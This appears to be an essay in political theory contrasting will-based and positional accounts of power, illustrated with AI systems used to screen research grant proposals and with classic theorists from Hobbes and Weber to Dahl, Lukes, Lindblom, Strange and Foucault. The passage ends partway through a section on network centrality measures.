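# Power as Structural Position and Power as Desire: Political Theory and the Influence of AI

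## What it means for power to depend on wants or on position

In political theory, power in its most general sense is the capacity to bring about effects, but theorists disagree about what must be true of an actor that has it. Will-based accounts treat power as the ability to carry out one's will or get what one favours. The best-known definition of this kind comes from the sociologist Max Weber, quoted in *The four dimensions of power* (2020), who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Positional accounts hold that a place in a structure, such as a desk that every file must cross, gives its occupant power regardless of what the occupant wants.

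The two accounts lead to the same conclusion about most powerful people. A head of government, for example, holds a central position and often gets what they want. The accounts lead to different conclusions about something that holds a central position but has no wants. Organisations now put AI systems in central positions.

### A foundation, a scoring system and a committee

Suppose a foundation awards research grants. An AI system scores each application, and a committee of three people decides which to fund. These steps form a decision flow, a sequence that ends in a decision. The committee may overrule any score, but its members are busy, so they read the high-scoring applications closely and barely read the others. Suppose also that the AI system wants nothing. It has no favourites among the applicants and no interest in keeping its role.

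The committee is the obvious candidate for having power over the grants because it makes the final decision. But an applicant to whom the AI system gives a low score may never get a serious reading, and a different score would have changed that. On a will-based account, it is hard to credit the system with any power, because it has no will to carry out. Perhaps the power belongs to the people who built or bought the system, though they may not have known how it would score this applicant. A defender of a positional account can say that the system has power because of its place in the process, but must then explain why a sieve, which also sorts what passes through it, does not have power over gravel.

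Real funders already work roughly this way. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona receives 500 to 700 applications a year for its health research programme. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation screens them. Three language models, trained on past proposals and their review scores, each sort new proposals into classes. If all three put a proposal in the bottom class, two human reviewers look at it, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes on to full peer review. In the 2023 call the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals; the reviewers confirmed the removal of 63 and sent the other 35 on to peer review. When reviewers asked what criteria the models applied, they were told that the models had none and only used statistical similarities between a proposal and earlier evaluations.

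In a trial the year before, the foundation ran the models alongside its ordinary process without acting on their output. Two reviewers agreed to discard one proposal the models had flagged, which the ordinary process went on to fund. Had the flag counted, the team would have lost its grant because of models that had no view of its work and two people who went along with them.

Other funders give AI a larger role, or none. In September 2026, Times Higher Education reported that CRANE, a British network, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person saw them (*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). In October, CRANE promised to redo the review (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026). Its public funder, UK Research and Innovation, had announced a more cautious plan in September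 to run AI on past applications and compare the results with the decisions people had made (UKRI, 2026). The European Research Council forbids its reviewers to delegate the evaluation at all. Under its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026), a reviewer may not even summarise a proposal with a private model on their own computer.

### Three ways of depending on a want

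The claim that power depends on desire can mean that powerful actors want power. It can mean that having power consists in getting what one wants, or in being able to get it. Or it can mean that power works only through intentional action. People often make all these claims at once, but in ordinary human cases one can be true while another is false.

Wanting power is not part of having it, though it may help explain who ends up with it. Suppose a woman inherits a controlling stake in the family firm but would rather teach piano and plans to sell. Until she sells, she can close a factory by signing a letter. She can therefore get what she wants by acting deliberately, even though she doesn't want the power that lets her do so. Conversely, a candidate who runs for office for thirty years and loses every time wants power badly but has none. The debate over whether AI systems will seek power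 is about the link between wanting power and gaining it. Settling that debate would leave open whether a system that seeks nothing can still have power.

A landlord whose rents double because the city builds a railway station beside his property gets what he wants without doing anything to bring it about. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) recounts that Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. Someone who gets their way nine times in ten whether or not they try has luck of 0.9 and decisiveness of zero. For Barry, an actor's power grows with the range of unfavourable preferences among other people under which the actor is still decisive. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa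 Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

Barry's distinction shows that "getting what one wants" is too loose as a definition of power. A will-based account must also say what the actor could get if others wanted something else. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what everyone else prefers. The landlord fails this test, because he could not have moved the station if the city had preferred another site.

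Dowding also noticed that some people are repeatedly lucky because of their position in society. Politicians who need to win the next election protect business without being asked, so capitalists in a capitalist democracy enjoy what he calls systematic luck. Lukes and Haglund think that calling this luck hides the capitalists' power. They argue that owners constrain politicians simply by carrying on their business, since a government's electoral prospects depend on how capitalists behave. A lasting match between one group's interests and what society produces is also poor evidence of chance. They cite the different course of income distribution and welfare provision in the Scandinavian countries as a sign that political choices determine how much power owners have. The objection is stronger against Dowding's capitalists than it would be against the landlord, because politicians have a reason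 to consider how owners might react, whereas nobody at the city planning office had the landlord in mind. But Dowding himself says that systematic luck attaches to locations in the social structure, which is very close to what a positional theorist means by power.

A clerk in a housing office might put new applications on top of the pile because the top is easier to reach. Flats run out every month before the office gets to the bottom of the pile, so the families there wait for years. The clerk stacks the applications deliberately but has never noticed the effect on these families. The clerk does not want power and has no preference about who gets a flat that the outcome could satisfy.

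Whether the clerk has power over the families depends on how closely power must be tied to intention. The philosopher Rainer Forst defines power as the capacity to influence other people's reasons so that they think or act differently, and he requires that the effect match the power-holder's intentions and not be "just a side effect". Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* quotes this view and proposes a looser one, in which an agent has power over an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The clerk could turn the pile over tomorrow, and so has power over who waits, whether or not anyone notices. Steven Lukes goes further in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, where he allows that power can have effects its holder never intended, including effects of failing to act.

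The foundation's AI system is more like the clerk than the heir or the landlord, except that the clerk could choose to act differently if told about the families. Gilabert writes about agential power, which works through the holder's intentional actions, and distinguishes it from powers such as water's power to dissolve sugar. The power of a classifier like the ones in Barcelona seems closer to water's. An AI system that plans and chooses among means would be harder to place, and much of the dispute about AI and power depends on whether its power counts as agential.

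### Power-to, power-over and their neighbours

This literature distinguishes power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, from power-over, the ability to affect what other people do or undergo. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, traces both to Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes first defined power as the excess of one person's power over another's. Eleven years later, in *Leviathan*, he defined it as a person's means to obtain some future good, which is power-to. The standard modern statement of power-over comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Abizadeh takes power-to as basic.

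"Power to" and "power over" can look like different things. *Social theory and the problem of power* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) quotes a passage arguing that a person can have the power to accomplish something alone, while power over someone always involves another person. Pamela Pansardi disagrees, at least about social life. *Conversation analysis and power* reports her view that both expressions refer to the same social facts, because in each case someone changes another person's incentives and obtains an outcome. The foundation example supports her view fairly well. The committee's power to award grants gives it power over researchers, who will reshape a project to please it. If researchers also start to write for the scoring system, the system affects their conduct in a way that looks like power over them, although nothing in the system aims at that effect.

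Having power also differs from exercising it. A committee that has never overruled a score may still be able to. Parietti, in *On the Concept of Power*, calls power the "modal concept" of politics, meaning that it concerns what could happen as well as what does. This makes power hard to observe. Suppose two committees have each followed the AI system's scores for ten years. The members of one read every application and happened to agree with the ranking, while the members of the other would have approved any ranking. Their records are identical, but only the second committee shows deference, the tendency to follow a recommendation whatever one's own judgement would have been. The difference would become visible only in a case where the scores were wrong.

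Influence, in the usual sense, is an effect that someone or something actually has on what people think or do. A dead author can have a great deal of influence but no longer has the power to do anything. Someone has authority when others accept their right to decide. The foundation's committee has authority and the AI system does not. This gives the committee an initial advantage, since Gilabert counts authority, along with money and knowledge, among the resources that enable people to exercise power. The advantage is not decisive, because the housing clerk has power despite having hardly any authority, and a monarch's authority brings hardly any power if the monarch signs whatever the ministers send.

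Whether force counts as power is more contentious. Forst denies that killing or imprisoning someone is an exercise of power, because it bypasses the victim's reasoning and treats the person as an object. Gilabert answers that a threat to imprison me moves me only if I believe you have the power to carry it out, so the physical ability must already count as power. That seems right, and it implies that an actor can have power over people without changing their minds, as when a low score removes an applicant from the pool.

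### What a concept of power is for

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, Peter Morriss argued that people need a concept of power for three purposes, which Lukes summarises in the dialogue with Hayward. The practical purpose is to know what we and others can bring about, and so whom to deal with. Barry's example was that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. The moral purpose is to know whom to hold responsible. The evaluative purpose is to judge a society by how far it leaves its citizens free from the power of others and able to meet their own needs.

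These lead to different conclusions about the foundation. For practical purposes, an applicant needs to know what affects the result, and the scoring system plainly does. Nobody can bribe the system, because it wants nothing, but people may be able to game it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues concede that someone might craft a nonsensical proposal that the models fail to flag. For an applicant, then, position is what matters, and wants matter only as a way to influence whoever has them.

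The AI system is a poor candidate for moral responsibility, since reprimanding a classifier achieves nothing. When the CRANE rejections came to light, academics criticised UKRI, the body behind the network, which fits Lukes's account of power. He argues that attributing power partly means assigning responsibility for outcomes, and that the powerful are those who could have made a difference by acting otherwise, whether or not they meant harm. He adds that such judgements are political as well as moral, because they concern what the powerful should now change.

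Lukes and Hayward disagree about which concept of power suits the evaluative purpose. Hayward's example is the housing market in older American cities, which disadvantages poor and racially oppressed people through the separate choices of many buyers, lenders and planners. Often none of them controls the result, but people produce it and could change it, and she thinks a concept of power that leaves it out serves critics of injustice badly. Lukes accepts that structures constrain people, but he reserves "power" for cases in which specifiable actors, alone or together, could make a difference. He thinks an agent-centred concept is enough for all of Morriss's purposes.

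Hayward's view is more convincing when the aim is to judge an arrangement as a whole, since a rejected applicant is no freer even if nobody intended the rejection. Lukes's is more convincing when the aim is to find someone who must answer for the result. Lukes and Haglund doubt that any definition of power is neutral between moral and political outlooks. If they are right, choosing between a will-based and a positional account partly means choosing which of these aims should come first.

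## Power as the ability to carry out one's will

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes tied power to what its holder wants by defining it as the means to some "future apparent good". The good is "apparent" because it seems good to the person pursuing it, though it may turn out not to be. Riches, friends and strength count as power because they serve ends that their holder has or may come to have. Later will-based accounts changed much of Hobbes's account but kept the link between power and its holder's ends.

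Hobbes called some powers natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. People use these, or good fortune, to acquire instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, which they use to acquire more. He compared the process to a heavy body gathering speed as it moves. He thought the greatest human power arises when most people consent to unite their powers in one person, who can then use them all as he wills.

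Power serves its holder's own ends, but how much of it he has depends largely on other people. Hobbes argued that a reputation for power is itself power, because people who need protection attach themselves to whoever seems able to provide it. Nobility is power only in countries that grant nobles privileges. Hobbes also called a person's worth his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. Buyers set this price, so an able general is worth much more in war than in peace, even if his abilities and ambitions stay the same.

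### Insecurity and conquest

Hobbes also attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only in death. In his account, people never stop wanting things, and they try to secure in advance the means to whatever they will want next. They also seek power because of their circumstances. Someone may be content with moderate power but still "cannot assure the power and means to live well" without getting more. Competitors for riches, honour or command get what they want by killing, subduing or supplanting one another.

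A farmer may want only to keep his field. When his neighbours begin to arm, he needs a gun, then a wall, then allies, who will expect something in return. He looks more and more like a man who loves power, although he still wants only the field. If nobody could take the field from him, he would have no reason to acquire any of these things.

Much of the restless desire for power therefore comes from people's situation, though Hobbes did not think all of it does. Even kings, who have the most power, try to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad. Once it is secure, they are free to pursue new and different desires, and only some of them go on seeking power. Some want fame from new conquests, some want ease and sensual pleasure, and others want admiration for a skill.

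Even conquest, which seems the clearest case for a will-based account, depends on more than the conqueror's will. To take a territory whose inhabitants resist, he needs thousands of soldiers to fight for him. If they stop obeying, he may want the territory as much as ever but have no means of taking it. Conquest is also weak evidence of a taste for power, since on Hobbes's explanation a king may go to war because he fears losing what he has.

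### Resistance and intended effects

Max Weber defined power as the ability to carry out one's will "despite resistance". Resistance makes power easier to detect. When two colleagues favour the same job candidate, nobody can tell from the hiring decision which of them has power, whereas a decision made over one colleague's objection is evidence that the other does. Weber's definition need not limit power to open conflict, since a person can be able to overcome resistance even when nobody resists. In *Power*, whose central essay dates from 1974, Lukes (2021) argues that political scientists who followed Weber nevertheless came to treat conflict as essential to power.

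In 1938, Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects, leaving out resistance. He treated power as a quantity, so that if two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. Russell saw that this comparison often fails. If two artists both want to paint well and become rich, and one paints well while the other becomes rich, there is no way to tell which has more power. His definition also covers only effects that someone actually produces, so a defender who wants to include unused power has to define power as the ability to produce intended effects.

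The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that power exists only in relation to someone else, so adding up the desires a person achieves measures the wrong thing. They also complained that Russell's definition covers both power and force. In their view, a robber who frightens a victim into handing over a wallet has exercised power, because the victim chose to comply. A robber who kills the victim and takes the wallet has used force, and has in a sense failed. By this standard, a conqueror has no power over the people he has to kill.

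### Dahl's measure

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl tried to make the idea precise enough for research. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right-hand side of the road. They all do, but most people would think him mad if he took this as proof of his power over them. A policeman does have power over the drivers when he orders them to turn left or right and most would otherwise have gone straight on. The drivers do as ordered in both cases, but they would have kept to the right without Dahl's command.

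Dahl accordingly measured the amount of A's power over B by subtracting one probability from another:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

The letter M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. If the chance that the Senate raises taxes is 0.4 when the President appeals for an increase on television and 0.1 when he does not, M is the difference, 0.3. A full description would also include the base of the President's power (the resources he can draw on), the means by which he uses those resources, and the scope of his power, which is the range of things he can get the Senate to do.

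In Dahl's main example, a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1 in 100, so M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If Dahl then threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

The professor wants Jones to read the book in both cases, and M rises from 0 to 0.98 because he changes how he tries to get Jones to do it. His power rests on the right to fail students, which comes with his post. If he secretly hoped Jones would refuse so that he could fail him, M would still be 0.98 as long as the threat had the same effect.

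Dahl recognised that his formula does not refer to wants. Suppose that whenever he asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, although he would otherwise have stayed at home. The probability that the boy stays at home is 0 with the request and 1 without it, so M is −1. Dahl calls this "negative power", and states that the measure does not depend on A's intent. A researcher must decide which response counts as positive, and may use A's intentions to decide but does not have to. If going swimming counts as positive, M is 1, even though the father did not want the boy to go.

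The formula also cannot establish that A caused the change. Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation, but he added two conditions: A's action must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. He gives the example of a company president whose officers carry out every policy he announces, but the head of the sales department turns out to have proposed each policy to him first.

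Dahl and two colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Ideally, they would have compared what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it, or did nothing. The two differences are P(passes, if for) − P(passes, if nothing) and P(passes, if nothing) − P(passes, if against). Adding them cancels the middle term, which was convenient because nobody had recorded when senators did nothing. But the researchers also had to treat each senator's final vote as a sign of what the senator had done beforehand. This created what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who did nothing before a vote, but always guessed the winning side and voted with it, would get the highest possible score without affecting any outcome.

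Having a will of his own would not be enough to make the chameleon influential. A senator with passionate opinions who happened always to agree with the majority would get the same score, and might have just as little effect. A senator is influential if the Senate would have voted differently had he acted differently. Establishing that requires better evidence about cause and effect, and a senator's wishes are only part of it.

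Lukes raises a further problem with cases in which two people each do enough to make B change course. Neither makes a difference to the result given what the other does, yet Lukes thinks both have exercised power. If a second professor had made the same threat to Jones, withdrawing the first threat would have left the probability at 0.99, and the first professor's M would have fallen to 0. The problem arises whatever either person intends.

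Dahl and his followers returned to wants when they studied real communities. In his research on New Haven, as Lukes describes it, Dahl recorded who had proposed the alternatives that were adopted, who had vetoed other people's alternatives, and whose proposals had failed. He counted the participants with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Nelson Polsby, who shared this approach, thought that direct conflict came closest to an experimental test of power. Lukes points out that neither man's definition of power requires conflict. Conflict matters because it supplies the second probability in the formula. If A wants one thing, B wants another and A prevails, an observer can reasonably assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. Wants are used here as evidence of power, and need not be part of what power is.

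### Control of the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz's definition depends on wants much more than Dahl's does. They hold that a power relationship exists when A and B are in conflict and B complies with A's wishes for fear of losing something he values more than defying A. They illustrate this with an armed sentry who orders strangers to halt. A trained soldier obeys because he believes in obeying sentries, so the sentry has exercised no power over him. Another man, who wants to die but cannot bring himself to kill himself, ignores the order, and the sentry shoots him. Bachrach and Baratz conclude that the dead man exercised power over the sentry, because he used the sentry's fear of punishment for neglecting his duty to get what he wanted.

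To an onlooker, this shooting would look exactly like the shooting of a saboteur, which Bachrach and Baratz classify as force. Only the victim's wishes distinguish the two. The advantage of a will-based account is that it can separate events that look the same from outside. The drawback for research is that wishes are hard to observe, and Bachrach and Baratz expected the complaint that they were asking investigators to read minds. They answered that courts routinely infer intent from behaviour.

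But their best-known idea, nondecision-making, fits this definition badly. Dahl and his followers studied who won when a community made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz argued that power also limits which questions come up for decision. In a small town that the sociologists Vidich and Bensman called Springdale, school administrators kept quiet about serious grievances because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it traditionally decided everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. A researcher who studied only decisions would have missed these grievances, because they never came to a vote.

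The leaders of Springdale issued no threats and may never have known what the administrators wanted. Bachrach and Baratz accept that such leaders can sustain a bias in the system "indirectly and unconsciously", but this hardly seems to be obtaining compliance with one's wishes through fear. In their 1970 book, which Lukes quotes, they went further, writing that anyone who consciously or unconsciously creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of conflicts has power. They still insisted that a nondecision is a kind of decision, and that an observer must be able to find a grievance somewhere.

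### The shaping of desires

Lukes calls Dahl's approach the one-dimensional view of power and Bachrach and Baratz's the two-dimensional view. His own three-dimensional view adds cases in which people have no grievance because power has prevented them from forming one. A may get B to do what B does not want, but A may also shape what B wants, for example by controlling information or through upbringing. Lukes suggests that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires one wants them to have.

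Lukes drops the requirement that the powerful mean to exercise power, although his account otherwise sounds like the most ambitious version of the will-based one, since the powerful get their way without meeting any resistance. He proposes to speak of people, groups and institutions exercising power "whether consciously or not", and admits that this revises ordinary usage. He defines A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a way that is contrary to B's interests, which makes no reference to A's will. When B's change of course also matches A's wishes, Lukes calls the exercise of power "successful", so getting one's way becomes a special case of power.

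His main evidence is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities. Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring cities in Indiana, were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean up its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that US Steel seldom intervened directly, but that its reputation alone kept the issue from coming up for a long time and later influenced the content of the law. One campaigner recalled that the company's executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing.

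Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it acted, so comparing the two cities alone cannot show that US Steel made the difference. Crenson also compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, which makes his explanation more credible. His finding is close to Hobbes's idea that a reputation for power is itself a kind of power. US Steel presumably preferred not to pay for cleaner air, so a will-based account can still cover the case if it allows that someone can exercise power by letting others guess what they want. A reader of Barry might call the company lucky because it got what it wanted without trying, but if the campaigners held back because they expected it to win a fight, its luck depended on its power.

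Cases in which people do not feel a grievance are harder to establish. Polsby objected that an infinite number of things fail to happen in any town, and that outsiders have no business choosing which of them matter. He was prepared to count outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get. Lukes replies that the difficulty of proving that someone exercised power does not show that nobody did. A researcher has to give grounds for thinking that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and explain how A prevented it. Lukes says that B must identify B's own real interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of A's power. His account therefore still depends on what B wants or would have wanted, even though it does not depend on A's intentions.

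### Power and mere causing

The main argument for keeping a will in the definition of power is that, if intention matters so little, it is harder to distinguish power from any other cause. People affect one another constantly. A driver who brakes suddenly delays everyone behind her, and a fashionable man's haircut sends others to the barber. A drought also changes what thousands of farmers do. Dahl's M could be high in all these cases if he had not restricted power to relations among people. A will offers a principled way to draw the line, because a general, unlike a drought, is trying to achieve something.

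Lukes accepts that a concept of power has to pick out the significant ways of affecting people, but he denies that there is only one test of significance. His own test is whether the effect is contrary to B's interests. The sociologist Talcott Parsons tied power to binding decisions that serve collective goals, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt tied it to a group's ability to act in concert. Lukes thinks that both definitions obscure conflict because they leave out the power that some people have over others. But they show that "significant" need not mean "intended by the holder".

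Unintended effects are a harder test for the argument. Suppose a village doctor moves to a house on a hill because she likes the view. Her neighbours think she must be avoiding a fever by the river, and many of them move uphill too. On Russell's definition she has exercised no power over where they live, which seems right as long as she doesn't know they are copying her. Then a friend tells her, and she realises she can get neighbours to leave a street by moving out of it. They respond to her as before, so a measure like M would not change, but she can now use their response for her own ends. The will-based account explains this gain well.

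Defining power as the production of intended effects works less well if she learns the truth and does not care. Suppose she moves again to have a bigger garden, knowing that thirty families will probably follow her. She does not intend them to, and would be just as happy if they stayed. By this definition she has exercised no power, which is hard to accept because she knew she could easily have prevented the upheaval. The definition has the same problem with an official whose routine decisions affect tenants he never meant to harm. Hayward and Lukes both reject the view that power consists only of conscious and intentional action, Lukes because he ties power to responsibility.

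A defender of the will-based account can retreat to a weaker claim. Perhaps the holder of power need not intend the effect, as long as the holder could have brought it about or prevented it by choosing to. This covers the indifferent doctor, the official and US Steel, which could have spoken up for clean air at any time, and it still excludes the drought. But the doctor's will now matters only in that she is able to choose, regardless of what she wants or whether she gets it.

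The argument from mere causing therefore supports requiring that power belong to something that can choose, but it gives little support to the idea that the powerful are those who get their way. Even the requirement of choice may reflect a theorist's purposes more than a fact about power. Dahl admitted that in common speech people also have power relations with animals and inanimate objects. He left these out because relations among human beings gave him enough to study, and because the social theories that interested him dealt only with those. Yet the actors in his formula included roles and offices, which have no wants apart from those of the people who fill them.

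## Power as a place in a structure

A minister's private secretary decides which papers go into the minister's box each evening. When she retires, her successor takes over the diary and the box, and everyone who wants the minister's attention starts writing to him. He may care much less about politics than she did. On a positional account, he has had power since his first morning because he now decides what the minister reads.

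Theorists who take this view disagree about what makes a position powerful. Some point to access to decision-makers, some to the way people adjust in advance to what the occupant might do, and some to the rules and categories within which everyone else has to act.

### Access to a ruler

In a 1954 dialogue about access to the ruler, the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that even the most absolute prince must trust reports and depend on his counsellors, as Grimaldi (2019) recounts in *The Solitude of Power*. The people who supply the reports therefore share in his power. Schmitt called the space they occupy the antechamber of power, and he thought that it grows as the ruler's own power grows.

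A king who takes over the decisions of a hundred town councils has far more questions to settle but no more hours in the day, so he has to rely on summaries and on someone to choose which questions he sees. Schmitt thought that concentrating power also isolates the ruler, who rises into "a sort of stratosphere" where he meets only the people who indirectly dominate him. The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin had held that sovereign power is indivisible. *In the Antechamber of Power* (2022) argues that Schmitt, like Schiller, Kafka and Walter Benjamin, portrayed the antechamber as the place where this power divides among counsellors, bureaucrats and clerks.

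In Prussia, for example, a royal order of 1852 required ministers to go through the minister-president before they reported to the king. Otto von Bismarck held that post for most of the period from 1862 to 1890, and the order helped him control what the king heard from the rest of the government. In March 1890 Wilhelm II, who wanted to consult ministers himself, demanded that Bismarck withdraw it. They had quarrelled about other things too, and Bismarck resigned. Without the order he would have kept his office, his experience and his ambitions, but lost his place between the king and the other ministers.

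Schmitt had personal reasons for writing about antechambers. He sided with the Nazis after 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* recounts that people came to see him as the regime's "Crown Jurist". He defended Hitler's extra-judicial killings of political opponents and worked to purge German jurisprudence of Jewish influence. Grimaldi connects the dialogue with Schmitt's interrogation at Nuremberg and reads it partly as self-defence, since Schmitt wanted the Americans to see him as an intellectual without access to power. The dialogue names Stalin and Roosevelt as men of tremendous power but never mentions Hitler.

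The argument about access does not depend on Schmitt's honesty, because it requires only that a ruler cannot find out everything for himself. The conclusion that suited Schmitt, that people without access to the ruler lack power, is much weaker, because they can still hold powerful positions elsewhere. A jurist who publishes a legal defence of murder may make it easier for officials to take part in the next murder, whether or not he ever meets the dictator.

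The mechanism also works without scheming courtiers, although real antechambers have contained plenty of them. One secretary might take bribes to put certain petitions on top of the pile. Another might sort petitions alphabetically and pass on the first twenty, because the king never reads more than that. Both affect which petitions the king grants. Bribery changes who benefits, but the honest secretary can harm a petitioner called Zimmermann as much as the corrupt one can.

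### Business that need not ask

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described a kind of power that works without contact between the powerful and the people who respond to them. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business has a privileged position in market democracies. Private firms decide how much to invest, whom to hire and where to build, but voters blame the government when jobs disappear. A government can forbid a firm to do something but cannot ordinarily order it to open a factory, so it has to offer inducements. Officials therefore consider how firms will react before choosing a policy.

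A town council might drop a plan to charge for waste water because the councillors expect the local tannery to move away, even if the tannery's owner never hears of the plan. They fear an ordinary business decision, which the owner would make for financial reasons and not to influence the town. Gary's leaders may have held back in a similar way from regulating US Steel, but Crenson's explanation relied on the company's reputation for power, which Lindblom's mechanism does not require. In a later essay, *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom stressed that a reform that hurts business can automatically lead to unemployment, without anyone intending a punishment.

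Dowding replies that people who benefit in this way are only lucky, but this is consistent with the benefit coming from their place in the economy. A different objection is that the owner's wants still matter. The councillors expect the tannery to leave because they assume that its owner wants to make money. If they knew that she loved the town and would stay at a loss, they could introduce the charge. Lindblom's defenders can answer that competition leaves her little choice, since an owner who ignores costs for long will lose her customers to cheaper rivals. Almost anyone who owns the tannery therefore has to behave as if they wanted profit when competition is strong. As competition weakens, the owner's own preferences matter more, and the will-based account explains more of what happens.

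It is also difficult to tell how much of a policy comes from anticipation, because firms do ask for what they want by lobbying, donating and advertising. Mobil Oil took out an advertisement to dispute Lindblom's analysis. A firm's position can give it power over a government, but the government also has power over the firm, which has to anticipate it in turn. The New York Review of Books's review of *Politics and Markets* attributes to Lindblom the general rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority, and that every form of authority uses markets.

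### Setting the terms on which others choose

Structural power, broadly, is any power someone has because of their place in a social structure. The political economist Susan Strange used the term more narrowly to mean the power to shape the structures in which other people, firms and states have to operate. She contrasted it with relational power, which is close to what Dahl measured. Germany used relational power in 1940 when it made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory. American structural power over the grain trade was less visible. The United States had shaped a market in which buyers and sellers protect themselves with futures, contracts that fix a price now for delivery later. The Soviet Union accepted this system when it bought grain, and no American official had to order it to.

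Strange located structural power in control over security, production, credit and knowledge. She compared these to the faces of a pyramid, each supporting the others, and argued that none is always the base. She thought Marxists had concentrated on production and missed the importance of credit. Banks can create credit without first saving up profits, so whoever has the confidence of borrowers and lenders helps decide which factories can be built. *Strangely inspired*, which argues for reviving her framework, puts more weight on knowledge because control over it has become a major source of economic and political authority.

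Someone with structural power changes what options other people have, or what they would lose by taking them, without apparently pressing them to take any particular one. In the 1950s and 1960s, oil-producing states were free to refuse the concessions that foreign companies wanted. But the royalties were so much larger than any other income that few states could afford to refuse, and Iran had suffered badly for expelling a company in 1951. The states could challenge the companies only after they had learned the oil business and used the royalties to build up their own finances. The companies were still as eager for oil as before, but they had less power because the states now had better alternatives.

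Much of this power is deliberate, and a will-based account can explain it. In *Structural power*, Guzzini (1993) separates several ideas that scholars of international relations had conflated under that name. One is Stephen Krasner's "metapower", the ability to change the rules of the game. Krasner's example was poorer countries' attempt to change the international institutions through which they dealt with richer ones. These countries knew what they wanted and tried to get it indirectly.

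Guzzini finds a different kind of structural power in the currency crisis of September 1992. German reunification had led to inflation, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, kept interest rates high to control it. The high rates encouraged speculators to bet against Britain's pound and Italy's lira, and so much money crossed borders that central banks soon decided they could not afford to resist. Much of Europe depended on Germany's currency, but the Bundesbank managed it as if it mattered only to Germany. If the central bank of a much smaller country had raised its rates for the same reason and with the same determination, the pound would hardly have moved. Germany's weight in the European system gave the Bundesbank power over Britain and explains why a policy aimed at German inflation had such large effects abroad.

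### Aims without an author

The French philosopher Michel Foucault went further in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), where he called power relations both intentional and nonsubjective. People pursue aims when they exercise power, and an observer can often work out what purpose a whole arrangement serves, even if no person or committee chose it for that purpose.

Foucault's best-known illustration, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), is the Panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. The cells form a ring around a tower, and an inspector in the tower can see into every cell without the prisoners seeing him. Because the prisoners never know when someone is watching, they have to behave as if someone always is, even when the tower is empty. Foucault pointed out that almost anyone can operate the Panopticon. If the director is away, his family,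 friends or even servants can take his place, and it does not matter whether they are motivated by curiosity, malice or a love of knowledge.

The Panopticon had a designer, so it illustrates the irrelevance of the occupant's motives better than it illustrates power without a designer. Foucault's discussion of examinations comes closer to illustrating the latter. An examination ranks people against one another, leaves a written record of each, and turns them into cases that can be compared with a norm. A teacher may mark scripts to find out who needs help, while the ministry collects the marks to compare schools and employers use them to shortlist applicants. Together they divide a generation into the able and the less able, and many pupils come to think of themselves in these terms. Each participant has a purpose, but perhaps none of them intended this division.

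Foucault's view explains why replacing the people in charge sometimes changes so little. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that power belongs to somebody. An examiner has power over a candidate because of the examiner's post, but a norm is not a post that anyone holds. Foucault accepted this and thought that people exercise power in their relations but that no one possesses it. *On structural power* (Hayward, 2018) adds that norms also work through incentives and bodily habits, so people may conform without accepting any justification for them. Someone who wants to know whether a particular adviser or gatekeeper has power needs a narrower idea of power than Foucault's.

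### Measuring a position

Network analysis makes the idea of a powerful place more exact. It represents a structure as a set of nodes, which may be people, offices or families, with ties between them. One common measure, betweenness centrality, reflects how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. For a node v, the formula is

C(v) = Σ gₛₜ(v) / gₛₜ

Here the sum covers every pair of nodes s and t other than v. gₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and gₛₜ(v) is the number of those that run through v. If a pair has two shortest paths and only one runs through v, the pair adds a half to v's score.

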